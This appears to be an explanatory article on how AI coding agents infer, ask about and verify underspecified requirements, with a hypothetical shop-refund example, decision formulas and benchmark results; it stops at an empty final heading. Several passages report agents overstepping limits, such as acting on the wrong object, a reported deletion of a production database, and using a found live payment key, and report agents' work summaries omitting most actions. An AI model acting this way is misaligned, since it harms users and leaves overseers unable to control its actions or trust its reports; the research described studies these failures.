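# How AI coding agents elicit requirements and how people check the results

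## From a short request to working software

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and works through many steps of a programming task without a person dictating each one. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are two examples. Users give these agents tasks in ordinary language, often in a sentence or two that leaves out most of what they want. Software engineers call finding out the rest requirements elicitation, and they have long done it by interviewing clients, watching people at work and showing them early versions. A coding agent has to do some of this work too, and somebody then has to check whether the finished software is what the user wanted.

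### What happens in a session

After the user types a request, the agent works in three phases that blend into each other, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*: it gathers context, takes action and verifies the results. For example, a user might ask it to fix a project's failing tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare its output with the expected output. The agent might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. Each step returns information, such as a file's contents or an error message, which the model uses to choose the next step. The user can interrupt at any point.

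Copilot cloud agent works in the background on its own temporary machine. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can start a task by researching the repository (the project's files and their history) and writing a plan. It then changes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched, and runs automated tests there. It can finish by opening a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main code. Until March 2026, every task involved a pull request. Since the update described in GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), users can look over the work on the branch first and open the pull request when they are ready. The next step is code review, in which someone reads and judges the change before it is merged.

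In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. In its example, a user requests a like button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result for the user to check. The model judges completeness by its own reading of the request, so if that reading is wrong, the agent can carry out every step without error and still produce the wrong button. The user may also have written none of the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and found that agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of them.

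### One sentence, two programs

Even a short, simple request can be misread. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." Two short Python programs fit this request.

```
def keep_one_copy(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def drop_every_repeated_item(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the first program returns [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of the 2. The second returns [1, 3, 4], removing both copies because 2 occurs more than once. The first program suits somebody cleaning up a mailing list, and the second suits somebody looking for the ticket numbers that only one person entered. Neither has a bug in the usual sense, and they give identical results on a list without repeats, so a test that uses [5, 6, 7] passes for both.

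Lahiri presents the first program as a language model's typical answer. He uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. A human developer narrows this gap by knowing the field and talking to the client, but a model, he argues, falls back on statistical patterns in its training data, which contain nothing about this user. As a remedy, he proposes a runnable statement of what the result must satisfy, which belongs with tests and metrics.

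The gap is older than AI. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on Imperial College London's website, compares it with the way programmers use other people's code libraries, pointing out that they rarely audit the thousands of lines they pull in and rely instead on a sparse description and many unwritten assumptions. A programmer using a library guesses how the code behaves, while a coding agent has to guess what its user wants. According to Lahiri, AI changes the problem partly because the amount of code grows faster than people can review it, and partly because generated code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, which makes its errors harder to spot than those in hand-written code.

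Every request leaves something open, even if only the variable names. Here, a request is *underspecified* when several programs would satisfy it but behave differently in ways the user cares about.

### Requirements, specifications and acceptance tests

The vocabulary for what the user cares about comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what to build. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) gives "requirement" three senses: a need that somebody perceives, a capability or property that the system shall have, and the document that records either. The first sense matters most for coding agents because it lets a requirement exist before anyone has written it down. Here, a requirement is one thing the user needs the software to do, or one limit the user needs it to respect, whether or not the user has said so.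 The user is the person whose wishes the software must meet, who in a company may be a client or a product owner rather than the person typing the prompt.

A specification is a written or executable statement of what the software should do, separate from how it does it. "Each number appears at most once in the result" is a specification, and many different programs satisfy it. An acceptance test is a runnable check that the delivered software meets a requirement. Glinz notes that clients typically use such tests to decide whether to accept a system. A program can match its specification and still fail the user if the specification misstates the requirement. Tests based on that specification will not expose the mistake.

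The *Foundation Level Handbook* (Glinz, van Loenhoud and colleagues, 2022) sorts requirements into three kinds: functional requirements, which concern a result or behaviour; quality requirements, such as speed, security or reliability; and constraints, which further narrow the choice of solutions. The handbook rejects the popular shortcut that functional requirements cover what the system does and quality requirements cover how it does it. Its counterexample is a physicist who needs software for a particle detector. Asked what the system shall do, the physicist would probably begin with the enormous volume of data it must handle, which is a quality requirement.

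Glinz and colleagues warn that people overrate explicit functional requirements and pay less attention to quality requirements and constraints, so a system can provide every listed function and still be unacceptable. An experiment with AI agents, *AM-Bench* (2026), compared complete task descriptions with versions in which one kind of information was vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the full description. When the constraints were unclear, completion was only 2.1 points lower, but compliance with the constraints was 73.0 points lower. Every run that completed the task without being given any constraints failed the constraint checks.

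The experiment's design explains part of that result, since an agent that never receives a rule can obey it only by luck or good inference. The contrast is still informative because work tends to stall when the goal is unclear, and some agents in the experiment paused to ask for information. When only the constraints are missing, agents complete the work and give the user something that looks finished.

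### Why requests leave so much out

Real requests to coding agents often say little beyond the task itself. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests from the SWE-chat collection and sorted their contents by type. In 88% of them, the user named only the bug to fix or the feature to build, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the problems in two standard benchmarks for coding agents. Few users said what the correct behaviour would be or why they wanted a feature. In controlled comparisons, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate on bug fixes by 8 points, and stating the motivation raised it on features by up to 7 points, while steps for reproducing a bug made no measurable difference. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, so length is a poor guide to how much of this information a request contains.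 The study covers only the first message of each session, however, and users often supply more later.

One reason people leave requirements unstated is that the most basic ones seem too obvious to mention. Glinz and colleagues explain this with the Kano model, which classifies product features by how customers react to them. Left to themselves, customers talk mainly about *satisfiers*, such as more lenses on a phone camera. They do not ask for *dissatisfiers*, such as GPS on a smartphone, because they cannot imagine the product without them, but they are very upset when one is missing. What counts as obvious also changes. In less than 20 years, the camera on a mobile phone went from a puzzling novelty to something everybody takes for granted.

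The person making the request may also wrongly believe that the agent has understood it. Glinz and colleagues use the term false shared understanding for cases where both parties think they agree but interpret the request differently. A fluent agent makes this more likely because its ability to adapt to loose language can conceal unresolved issues, as *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) cautions. In logs of real sessions, the misunderstanding shows up when developers correct the agent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes of a developer visibly pushing back. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes, and in 44.10% of those the developer had left a consequential gap in the prompt. One developer asked for pagination and meant pages to click through, but the agent built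 a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls.

A language model assigned the causes in these figures, and its labels matched the human experts' only 72% of the time. The count also omits developers who fixed the code without saying so and those who never noticed the problem. Those who never noticed matter most for software that looks finished.

Other gaps exist because the user has not yet decided what they want, and some appear only once the user has something to look at. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages from developers who worked with AI assistants in their code editors. It describes their practice as progressive specification, in which people refine what the assistant produces instead of describing the whole task at the start. Requirements engineers have long used prototypes, which are rough early versions, for the same purpose, and Glinz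 and colleagues recommend them for characteristics that people cannot easily define up front.

A requirement can be *stated*, *implicit* (the user has it in mind but has not said it) or *undecided*. Someone reading a session log often cannot tell the last two apart, because a correction in the fifth message looks the same whether the user wanted the change all along or thought of it a minute earlier. The difference matters in practice because an agent may be able to infer an implicit requirement from the existing code or the user's habits, but somebody has to make the decision when a requirement is undecided.

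### A constructed example: cancelling an order

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to "let customers cancel an order and get their money back." The shop sells ordinary stock and some made-to-order goods, such as mugs with a customer's name on them.

The request has at least three sensible readings. Customers may cancel only before the shop dispatches the parcel. Or they may also cancel later, up to 14 days after delivery. Or they may cancel any order at all, except for custom goods. Each reading leads to a different program, and the programs treat the same customers differently:

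| Order | Before dispatch only | Also within 14 days of delivery | Any order except custom goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mug, not yet dispatched | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Plain mug, delivered 5 days ago | No refund | Refund | Refund |
| Plain mug, delivered 40 days ago | No refund | No refund | Refund |
| Custom mug, not yet dispatched | Refund | Refund | No refund |

The case in the first row is the dangerous one because anyone would try it first, and all three programs handle it the same way, just as both duplicate-removers handle a list without repeats the same way. An owner who orders a plain mug, cancels it and sees the refund arrive still can't tell which of the three programs the agent wrote.

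The request leaves out more than the time limit. It does not specify whether the money goes back to the customer's card or becomes store credit. The owner probably assumes it goes to the card, which makes this an implicit requirement. The request also does not specify whether a customer who bought three items can cancel one of them. If the owner has never thought about partial cancellation, it is undecided, and reading the shop's code will not reveal the owner's view. These are functional requirements, while speed and privacy are quality requirements. Speed is ambiguous because it could mean how fast the page responds or how soon the money arrives. Privacy requires that customers cannot open or cancel each other's orders, which few shop owners would think to mention.

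### From the request to the audit record

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* describes how a short request can become more precise in stages, from natural intent through clarification to a structured specification, then to machine-executable constraints, and finally to a formal specification. Adding human checks gives the following full sequence.

1. The user makes a request.
2. The agent infers what it can of the missing requirements from the code, the project's history and the user's habits.
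3. The agent asks clarifying questions, which are questions whose answers could change what it builds.
4. The agent shows the user how it has understood the task, and the user confirms or corrects this.
5. The agent or the user turns the requirements into acceptance tests and into metrics, numbers with a threshold for success, such as a page that responds within one second.
6. The agent or a separate tool records trace links, which connect each requirement to the tests and the code that are meant to serve it.
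7. The agent writes the code and runs the tests, while a person approves or refuses particular actions, such as a command that touches the shop's payment account.
8. A reviewer reads the pull request and decides whether to merge it.
9. The system keeps an audit record of what the user asked, what the agent did and who approved it.

Many sessions skip most of these steps. In the single software project that *Codified Context* (2026) measured, about 13% of 283 sessions followed a workflow of planning, execution and review, and the rest went straight to writing or debugging code. Even a session that follows every step may not catch an early mistake, because most steps take their material from the ones before. For example, if the agent settles on cancellation before dispatch at the second step, but the owner wanted the 14 days, the later steps may simply build on the wrong rule.

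## Inferring requirements from the code, the history and the user's habits

A coding agent can learn a good deal before it asks the user anything. The repository holds the existing code and its tests, and often a file of instructions for agents. The issue tracker, where people report bugs and request features, holds old discussions. Some agents also keep notes from earlier sessions. In the hypothetical shop, an agent working on order cancellation might find the following:

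| Source | What the agent might find | What it still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tests | Orders move from paid to dispatched to delivered, and a refund function sends money to the customer's card | Whether customers may cancel after dispatch |
| Instruction file | Store money as whole cents, and run the tests before finishing | Anything about the shop's cancellation policy |
| Issue thread | The owner once refused to take back a mug with a name on it because nobody else would buy it | Whether the refusal covers a mug that nobody has printed yet |
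| Memory of earlier sessions | The owner wanted customers to get an email when an order changed | Whether the owner wants one for cancellations too |

Existing code is most useful for inferring requirements that the new feature shares with old ones. If every other order page checks that the logged-in customer placed the order, the cancellation page almost certainly needs the same check, even though the owner never mentioned privacy. Code is weaker evidence about a policy the shop has never had, because it shows what somebody built, which may not be what the owner wants next. Some of the code may also be based on an earlier agent's guess. Once a person merges that guess, nothing in the code marks it as one, and the next agent will treat it as the way the shop works.

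An issue thread can give the reason for a rule, which code often lacks. The owner's remark about the mug suggests that the owner objects to being left with unsellable stock, so cancelling before the workshop prints the name might be fine, though this is a guess based on one old reply to one customer.

### Instruction files and their age

Instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, mostly cover how to work on a project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found them in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. Their rules most often concerned code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. These topic labels are rough, because language models assigned them and a human reviewer agreed with their choice of subject area only about half the time. *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier study of 2,303 such files, found that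 few covered security (14.8%), performance (14.5%) or the user interface (8.7%). The quality requirements that users tend to leave out of their requests are therefore often missing from these files too.

Zarzycki also found that 74.0% of the directives gave no reason. Suppose the shop's file contains the rule "never delete an order." An agent that sees only the rule can't tell why it was written. Perhaps the accountant needs the records, so a cancelled order must stay in the database with its refund attached. The rule could also have been a stopgap during a data migration, and may no longer matter.

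These files also go out of date, and agents tend to follow them anyway. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each added a feature to every project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

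Xu and Wu attribute this to the way the model receives each source. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that text planted in a web page cannot take over the agent. When the user's own instruction file included one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, the file in each project was outdated and the code was current. If a team is halfway through moving to a new convention, the old code is outdated, and the same sentence could lead the agent to copy it.

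Stale lines in a project's instruction file can waste an agent's work without spoiling the result. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three such lines from real projects, including a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents acted on that command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The agents nearly always fixed the bug in the end, but none corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

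### How much agents miss

A failed test does not show whether the agent misunderstood the task or understood it and wrote bad code. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases using 163 real changes from 31 Python and Java projects. Each task pairs a request with the pull request that resolved it and the project's tests. The researchers built reference answers for the requirements, the plan and the code.

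For the requirements, the researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they need to know before they start coding, and sorted the answers into six categories, such as functional intent, business meaning and interfaces. Language models compared each request with the repository and the finished pull request, and wrote question-and-answer pairs for what the request had left out. Another model checked the pairs against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed them. The tasks had an average of 4.5 unstated requirements each. One request described a bug in which importing a tab-separated file removed spaces at the ends of values even with trimming switched off. The unstated requirement was that the fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files.

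For the plan, a model divided the developers' change into steps. A coding agent then followed each step, and if the resulting code was not equivalent to the developers' own, another model revised the step. The developers' change and its tests already provided a reference for the code.

Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) attempted every task twice with each of six models from mid-2026. On average they solved 31.5%. For each failure, a language model compared the run's record with the reference answers and identified the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Its label matched the human consensus in 46 of 50 sampled cases. Failures to recover requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pairing of agent and model, and were the largest category of failure in most pairings. Failures in requirements and planning together accounted for 46.7% of all runs,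 or about two thirds of the failures.

The design probably inflates the share of failures attributed to missed requirements. A run with both a missed requirement and broken code counts only as a requirement failure. The reference answers also draw on the finished pull request, which the agents could not see, so some of the "implicit" requirements may have been decisions that the developers made while working on it. The agents could not have found those by reading, and they had nobody to ask.

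But agents also missed things that a repository does show. Codex covered only 42.0% of the points about code structure and naming. The software around the model also affected how often requirement failures occurred. Codex and Claude Code each solved about 40% of the tasks with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but requirement failures made up 26.4% of Codex's runs and 40.5% of Claude Code's.

### Learning one user's habits

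Some users are unclear in the same way every time. A user who asks an assistant to "normalize" a column of numbers may always mean rescaling it by its average and spread, while the assistant rescales the values to the range from 0 to 1. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce CAPA, a benchmark for learning such habits from earlier sessions.

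The benchmark consists of conversations with simulated users, which language models generated from short Python exercises with tests. Each user has a fixed way of speaking and a fixed combination of two ways of being unclear, such as leaving out context or using a term with a personal meaning. There are 600 sessions in 60 groups of ten. In each group, five finished sessions serve as the history and the other five as the test. The assistant has eight turns to produce working code and can use any of them to ask a question.

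Access to the same user's history mainly helped assistants reach the right program sooner. Averaged over 12 models, it raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points on the first turn and by 6.8 points within eight turns. It also saved 0.81 turns per session, but fewer questions than that, because some of those turns would have been failed attempts at the code.

Much of the gain depended little on knowing the user. For three of the models, the researchers swapped in five finished sessions from other users. The table shows how often each model succeeded on the first turn.

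| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

GPT-5.5 did almost as well with strangers' sessions as with the user's own, perhaps because any finished session shows what kind of detail people tend to leave out. Only GLM-5.2 did much better with the user's own sessions. Another experiment, *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), found that the third coding session took 6 turns when the agent had memory and 10 when it didn't.

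### Preferences that have gone out of date

Unlike the simulated users in CAPA, real users change their habits. Suppose the shop's payment provider broke down last spring, and the owner told the agent to issue refunds as store credit temporarily. The agent's memory now contains the line "refunds: store credit," and the owner has just asked for a way for customers to get their money back.

Memory systems often store a preference as a general instruction without the circumstances behind it, then retrieve it because its wording resembles the new task, according to *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) notes that a memory that only returns the most similar passages cannot rank outdated ones lower. Storing the correction may not be enough, since *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that agents sometimes act on the old version of a fact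 even when they also have the new one. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests general assistants and not coding agents, the system best at tracking changed preferences still used the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

A remembered fact about code is easier to check than a remembered preference. GitHub (2026) describes storing each fact that Copilot learns about a repository with references to the supporting code, so that the agent can recheck that code before relying on the fact. The code can't confirm, for example, that the owner still wants store credit. For preferences, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot may keep a quotation from the user and "uses its best judgment" about whether it still applies. Copilot also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, but each successful use may restart that period, so a wrong preference that keeps being used can survive.

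### Guessing a feature and guessing a permission

If the agent wrongly chooses store credit, the owner or a reviewer can still catch the mistake while the code is on a branch. Other guesses take effect at once. For example, to test the new refund button, the agent might use the shop's live payment key, which it found in a settings file, and refund a real customer's order. Existing code is reasonable evidence of what the owner wants the software to do, but finding a key in a file is no evidence that the owner allows the agent to use it.

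Memory can blur this distinction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how an agent can gradually come to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to make a purchase without confirmation.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures wrong guesses about permission with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It contains 69 families of routine operations work, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The requests are harmless, and each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The project, the tools and the correct action stay the same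 across all 32, so any difference in the agent's behaviour comes from the wording and not from a harder task. After each run, a program checks the changes to the system against a list of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone.

In the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. The share of all runs was lower, 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often stopped without changing anything.

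How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and within bounds. When it used the vaguest phrases, such as "the old one", which fitted several candidates, only 8.6% were. Agents acted almost as often in high-stakes runs (64.0%), where they could do more damage, as in low-stakes ones (65.5%).

Ji and colleagues used mostly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and switched off all confirmation prompts. Their figures therefore measure how often these agents overstep when nobody can stop them, and in everyday use a person often can. But they also cite a real incident from 2026, in which an agent working on a test environment at the software company PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

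In the logs, agents pick a plausible object from the surrounding context and act on it. This is useful for filling in a feature, where a wrong choice usually means some rework, but it is a poor way to decide which database to delete. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, those who intervened mostly corrected misunderstood tasks and less often stopped risky actions. But a wrong guess about permission can do far more harm than a wrong guess about the task. An agent should therefore get a person's approval for risky actions rather than infer it from silence, even when it can safely infer the rest of the task.

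### Silent assumptions

Inference also introduces an error that is hard to see, because the agent fills a gap without mentioning it and nobody knows there was a choice to make. In the shop, the agent might see the "dispatched" status in the code and let customers cancel only before that point. The owner's trial order would not reveal this rule.

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often such assumptions get past tests. They removed details from 49 short programming problems, gave the models one test for what remained and kept hidden tests for what they had removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test in 94.3% of its attempts, but on average across the problems, 54.5% of its passing solutions failed a hidden test. For GPT-4.1, the average was 63.5%. On more than 90% of the problems, a model's passing solutions either all met the hidden requirements or all violated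 them, so running the model several times and looking for differences between its solutions would have caught few of these errors. The sample is small, and the models could not have guessed some of the hidden requirements, such as reversing any string that contains no letters.

One remedy is for the agent to list its assumptions. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, defines an implicit assumption as something the request does not state but the code treats as true, where a different choice would also have satisfied the request and made the program behave differently. Wu's system gives a model the request and the finished code, and prompts it to list every decision that the request did not require, each with a realistic alternative. The user can then confirm or change an entry, and the system rewrites only the code that it links to that entry. For the shop, the list might look like this:

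- Customers can cancel until the shop dispatches the parcel. Alternative: up to 14 days after delivery.
- Refunds go to the original card. Alternative: store credit.
- Custom goods follow the same rule as ordinary stock. Alternative: customers cannot cancel them.
- The refund includes the delivery charge. Alternative: the price of the goods only.

The owner can correct the first line in seconds without reading any code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that saves such decisions in an editable list and turns each one into tests. In a study with 14 programmers, this helped the programmer and the agent stay in agreement.

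Such lists are rarely complete. Wu's 180 tasks contained an average of 3.8 known assumptions each. Compared with the reference list of assumptions, the best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 means finding every assumption and listing no wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but it had also drafted the reference list. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

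An assumption may be missing from the list because the agent left it out of its report or because the agent never noticed it. Better reporting can fix the first problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' reports in 5,851 real sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven. Agents can often supply the missing information when asked. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, put 4,799 questions to agents about their own work on 37 coding tasks, and the agents answered 93.6% correctly. A reader who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. Xu and Wu also used the sentence they added to the instruction file to tell agents to report any conflict between documentation and code. Codex had mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs before the addition and reported conflicts in all 80 after it.

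Asking does not help with an assumption the agent never noticed. The 4,799 questions came from records of the agents' work, so they covered only things the agents had come across. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, 2026) also found that models struggle to tell complete instructions from underspecified ones, and an agent that thinks a request is complete will not report a gap. The list for the shop leaves out partial cancellation, and the owner could approve all four lines without noticing the omission.

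## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

An agent that has read the code, the issue threads and its own notes may still find several ways to interpret a request. It can pick one and carry on, or ask the user. A question takes the user's time and attention, and a wrong guess leads to rework, so the choice depends on how the interruption compares with the rework.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent lists the possible readings of a request and gives each one a probability, p_i. If it proceeds without asking, it builds the most probable reading. That reading is wrong with probability 1 − max p_i, and a wrong guess costs C in rework. If the agent instead asks a question that settles the matter, it pays only the cost of asking, k. Asking is the better choice when

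(1 − max p_i) × C > k

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical shop assigns a probability of 0.7 to cancellation before dispatch only, 0.2 to cancellation up to 14 days after delivery, and 0.1 to cancellation of any order except custom goods. Replacing a wrong rule would take 60 minutes, and answering a question would take the owner 5. If the agent implements the first reading without asking, the expected rework is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, which is more than 5, so it should ask. If an old issue thread raised the probability of that reading to 0.95, the expected rework would fall to 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, and the agent should proceed.

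If asking takes five minutes and a wrong rule takes an hour to undo, asking and going ahead break even when the most likely reading has a probability of 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92. If a wrong rule took ten hours to undo, the agent would need to be more than 99% sure before going ahead, but if it took ten minutes, 50% would be enough.

A simpler method ignores the stakes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and to ask whenever the rating reaches a fixed threshold. One threshold can be right for only one ratio of asking cost to rework cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Value of Information* and use a more general form of the rule above. They define a question's value as the expected result of the agent's best action after hearing the answer, minus that of its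 best action now. The agent asks the question with the highest value minus the cost of asking, and stops when no question is worth asking. The shop calculation is the special case in which the right program has no loss, every wrong one has a loss of C, and the answer removes all doubt.

In this framework, a language model assigns probabilities to the readings, proposes questions, predicts how the user would answer under each reading, and revises the probabilities for each possible answer. Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In one test, naming the right animal earned 1 point and the right diagnosis earned 10. When each question deducted 0.01 points, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold.

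None of those tasks involved programming, where C is harder to estimate. Changing the cancellation rule takes little work on the day the agent writes it, but much more once the refund emails and the accounts depend on it. If nobody notices the mistake, nobody fixes it, and customers don't get the refunds they should have had.

### Information gain

An agent can also compare questions by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty on average. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits as entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the probability of interpretation i. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all interpretations are equally likely. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), a study of communication between language models, defines information gain as the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it. The paper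 distinguishes this from the net value of a question, which also depends on how useful the answer is and how much effort it takes to get.

The two measures can rank the same questions differently. The three readings in the shop example have an entropy of 1.16 bits. For the last question in this table, suppose the agent also assigns equal probability to four reasons why customers cancel, whichever rule the owner wants.

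| Question to the owner | Information gain | Expected rework avoided | After the 5-minute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these three rules do you want? | 1.16 bits | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Can customers cancel after dispatch? | 0.88 bits | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Can customers cancel a custom mug before dispatch? | 0.47 bits | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Which of these four reasons do customers usually give? | 2.00 bits | 0 minutes | −5 minutes |

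Asking about dispatch avoids 12 of the 18 minutes of expected rework. The matter is settled if the owner says no. If the owner says yes, which has a probability of 0.3, two readings remain with probabilities of two thirds and one third, and the agent still expects 20 minutes of rework. On average, 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes of rework remain.

The question about reasons has the highest information gain but no value, because the agent would write the same program whatever the owner answered. This can happen whenever the agent is uncertain about things that don't affect the program. Information gain also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. An agent that considers two labels for the cancel button equally likely would gain a full bit from asking, but anyone can change a label in a minute. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents that use tools such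 as booking systems, and rewards questions that reduce uncertainty and also make later tool use more reliable.

### Finding ambiguity by running programs

Both calculations start from a list of readings, and an agent cannot ask about a reading it has missed. One way to find more is to have a model write several programs for the same request and check whether they behave differently. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *ClarifyGPT*, an early system that works in four steps:

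1. A model writes some test inputs, and the system alters them to produce more.
2. The model writes several programs for the request.
3. The system runs every program on every input. If all the outputs match, it treats the request as clear and asks nothing.
4. If the outputs differ, the system groups the programs by their outputs, takes one from each group, and has the model write a question about the difference.

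For the earlier request to remove duplicates, the two programs would return different results on the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], and the system would ask the user which result they want.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that ClarifyGPT asks nothing when all the programs the model writes share the same assumption, even if the request is ambiguous. This is probably common, since a model's solutions rarely differed on the hidden requirements in DevIntent. ClarifyGPT can also ask about a clear request when a bug makes one program behave differently from the others.

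The newer system that Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *CONTRA* starts from possible questions and writes programs to test them:

1. A model proposes questions, each with two plausible answers, until two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a limit.
2. The model drops questions that have nothing to do with what the program must do. It also drops questions that the request already answers, but only if it can cite the text that answers them.
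3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
4. The system runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, which limits the harm from a single bug. The question survives if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
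5. The agent asks the surviving questions one at a time. After each reply, it reconsiders which of the others it still needs to ask.

In the shop example, CONTRA might consider asking whether customers can cancel after delivery. Three programs would not allow it, and three would allow it for 14 days. For a plain mug delivered five days ago, the first three would give no refund and the other three would give one, so CONTRA would keep the question. It would drop a question about whether to store cancellation dates in the orders table or a separate one, because all six programs would refund the same customers. It would already have dropped the question about customers' reasons at the second step.

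CONTRA therefore removes many questions that have no value, but it does not estimate how valuable the others are. It keeps a question even if the answer makes a difference only for one very rare kind of order. The answer may also matter when the check finds no difference, since seven inputs may miss the relevant case.

*CONTRA* reports results on a benchmark introduced in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which comes from largely the same Peking University group. Two annotators deleted one to three details from each of a set of fully described programming puzzles to make 419 underspecified tasks. For every deletion, they recorded a key question and its answer. The benchmark also includes 80 complete puzzles, on which any question is unnecessary. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that match a key question it has not already asked, and *recall* is the share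 of key questions that the agent asks. The F1 score combines the two.

The comparison covered agents built on four models. Besides ClarifyGPT, it included a plain prompt telling the agent to ask a question or write code, and a method from *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) in which a second agent reviews whether the first should ask. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Plain prompt | Second agent | ClarifyGPT | CONTRA |
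|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9 | 17.1 | 19.9 | 35.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.1 | 29.2 | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 37.6 | 17.1 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 42.4 |
| Average | 25.3 | 27.3 | 20.4 | 41.2 |

On average, 16.6% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a key question, compared with 45.4% of CONTRA's. But CONTRA asked only 38.0% of the key questions, so it left most of the missing details to guesswork.

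With GPT-5-mini, running the programs contributed less to this result than two other steps did. Removing the program check lowered the F1 score from 35.4 to 32.6. Removing the check for questions that the request already answers lowered it to 29.1, and removing the step that reconsiders the remaining questions after each reply lowered it to 26.7. The program check also takes a lot of computation, at six programs per question. A faster version runs it only on questions that the agent is about to ask, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. The F1 score changed little for three of the models but fell from 50.5 to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

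### Detecting a gap, asking about it and using the answer

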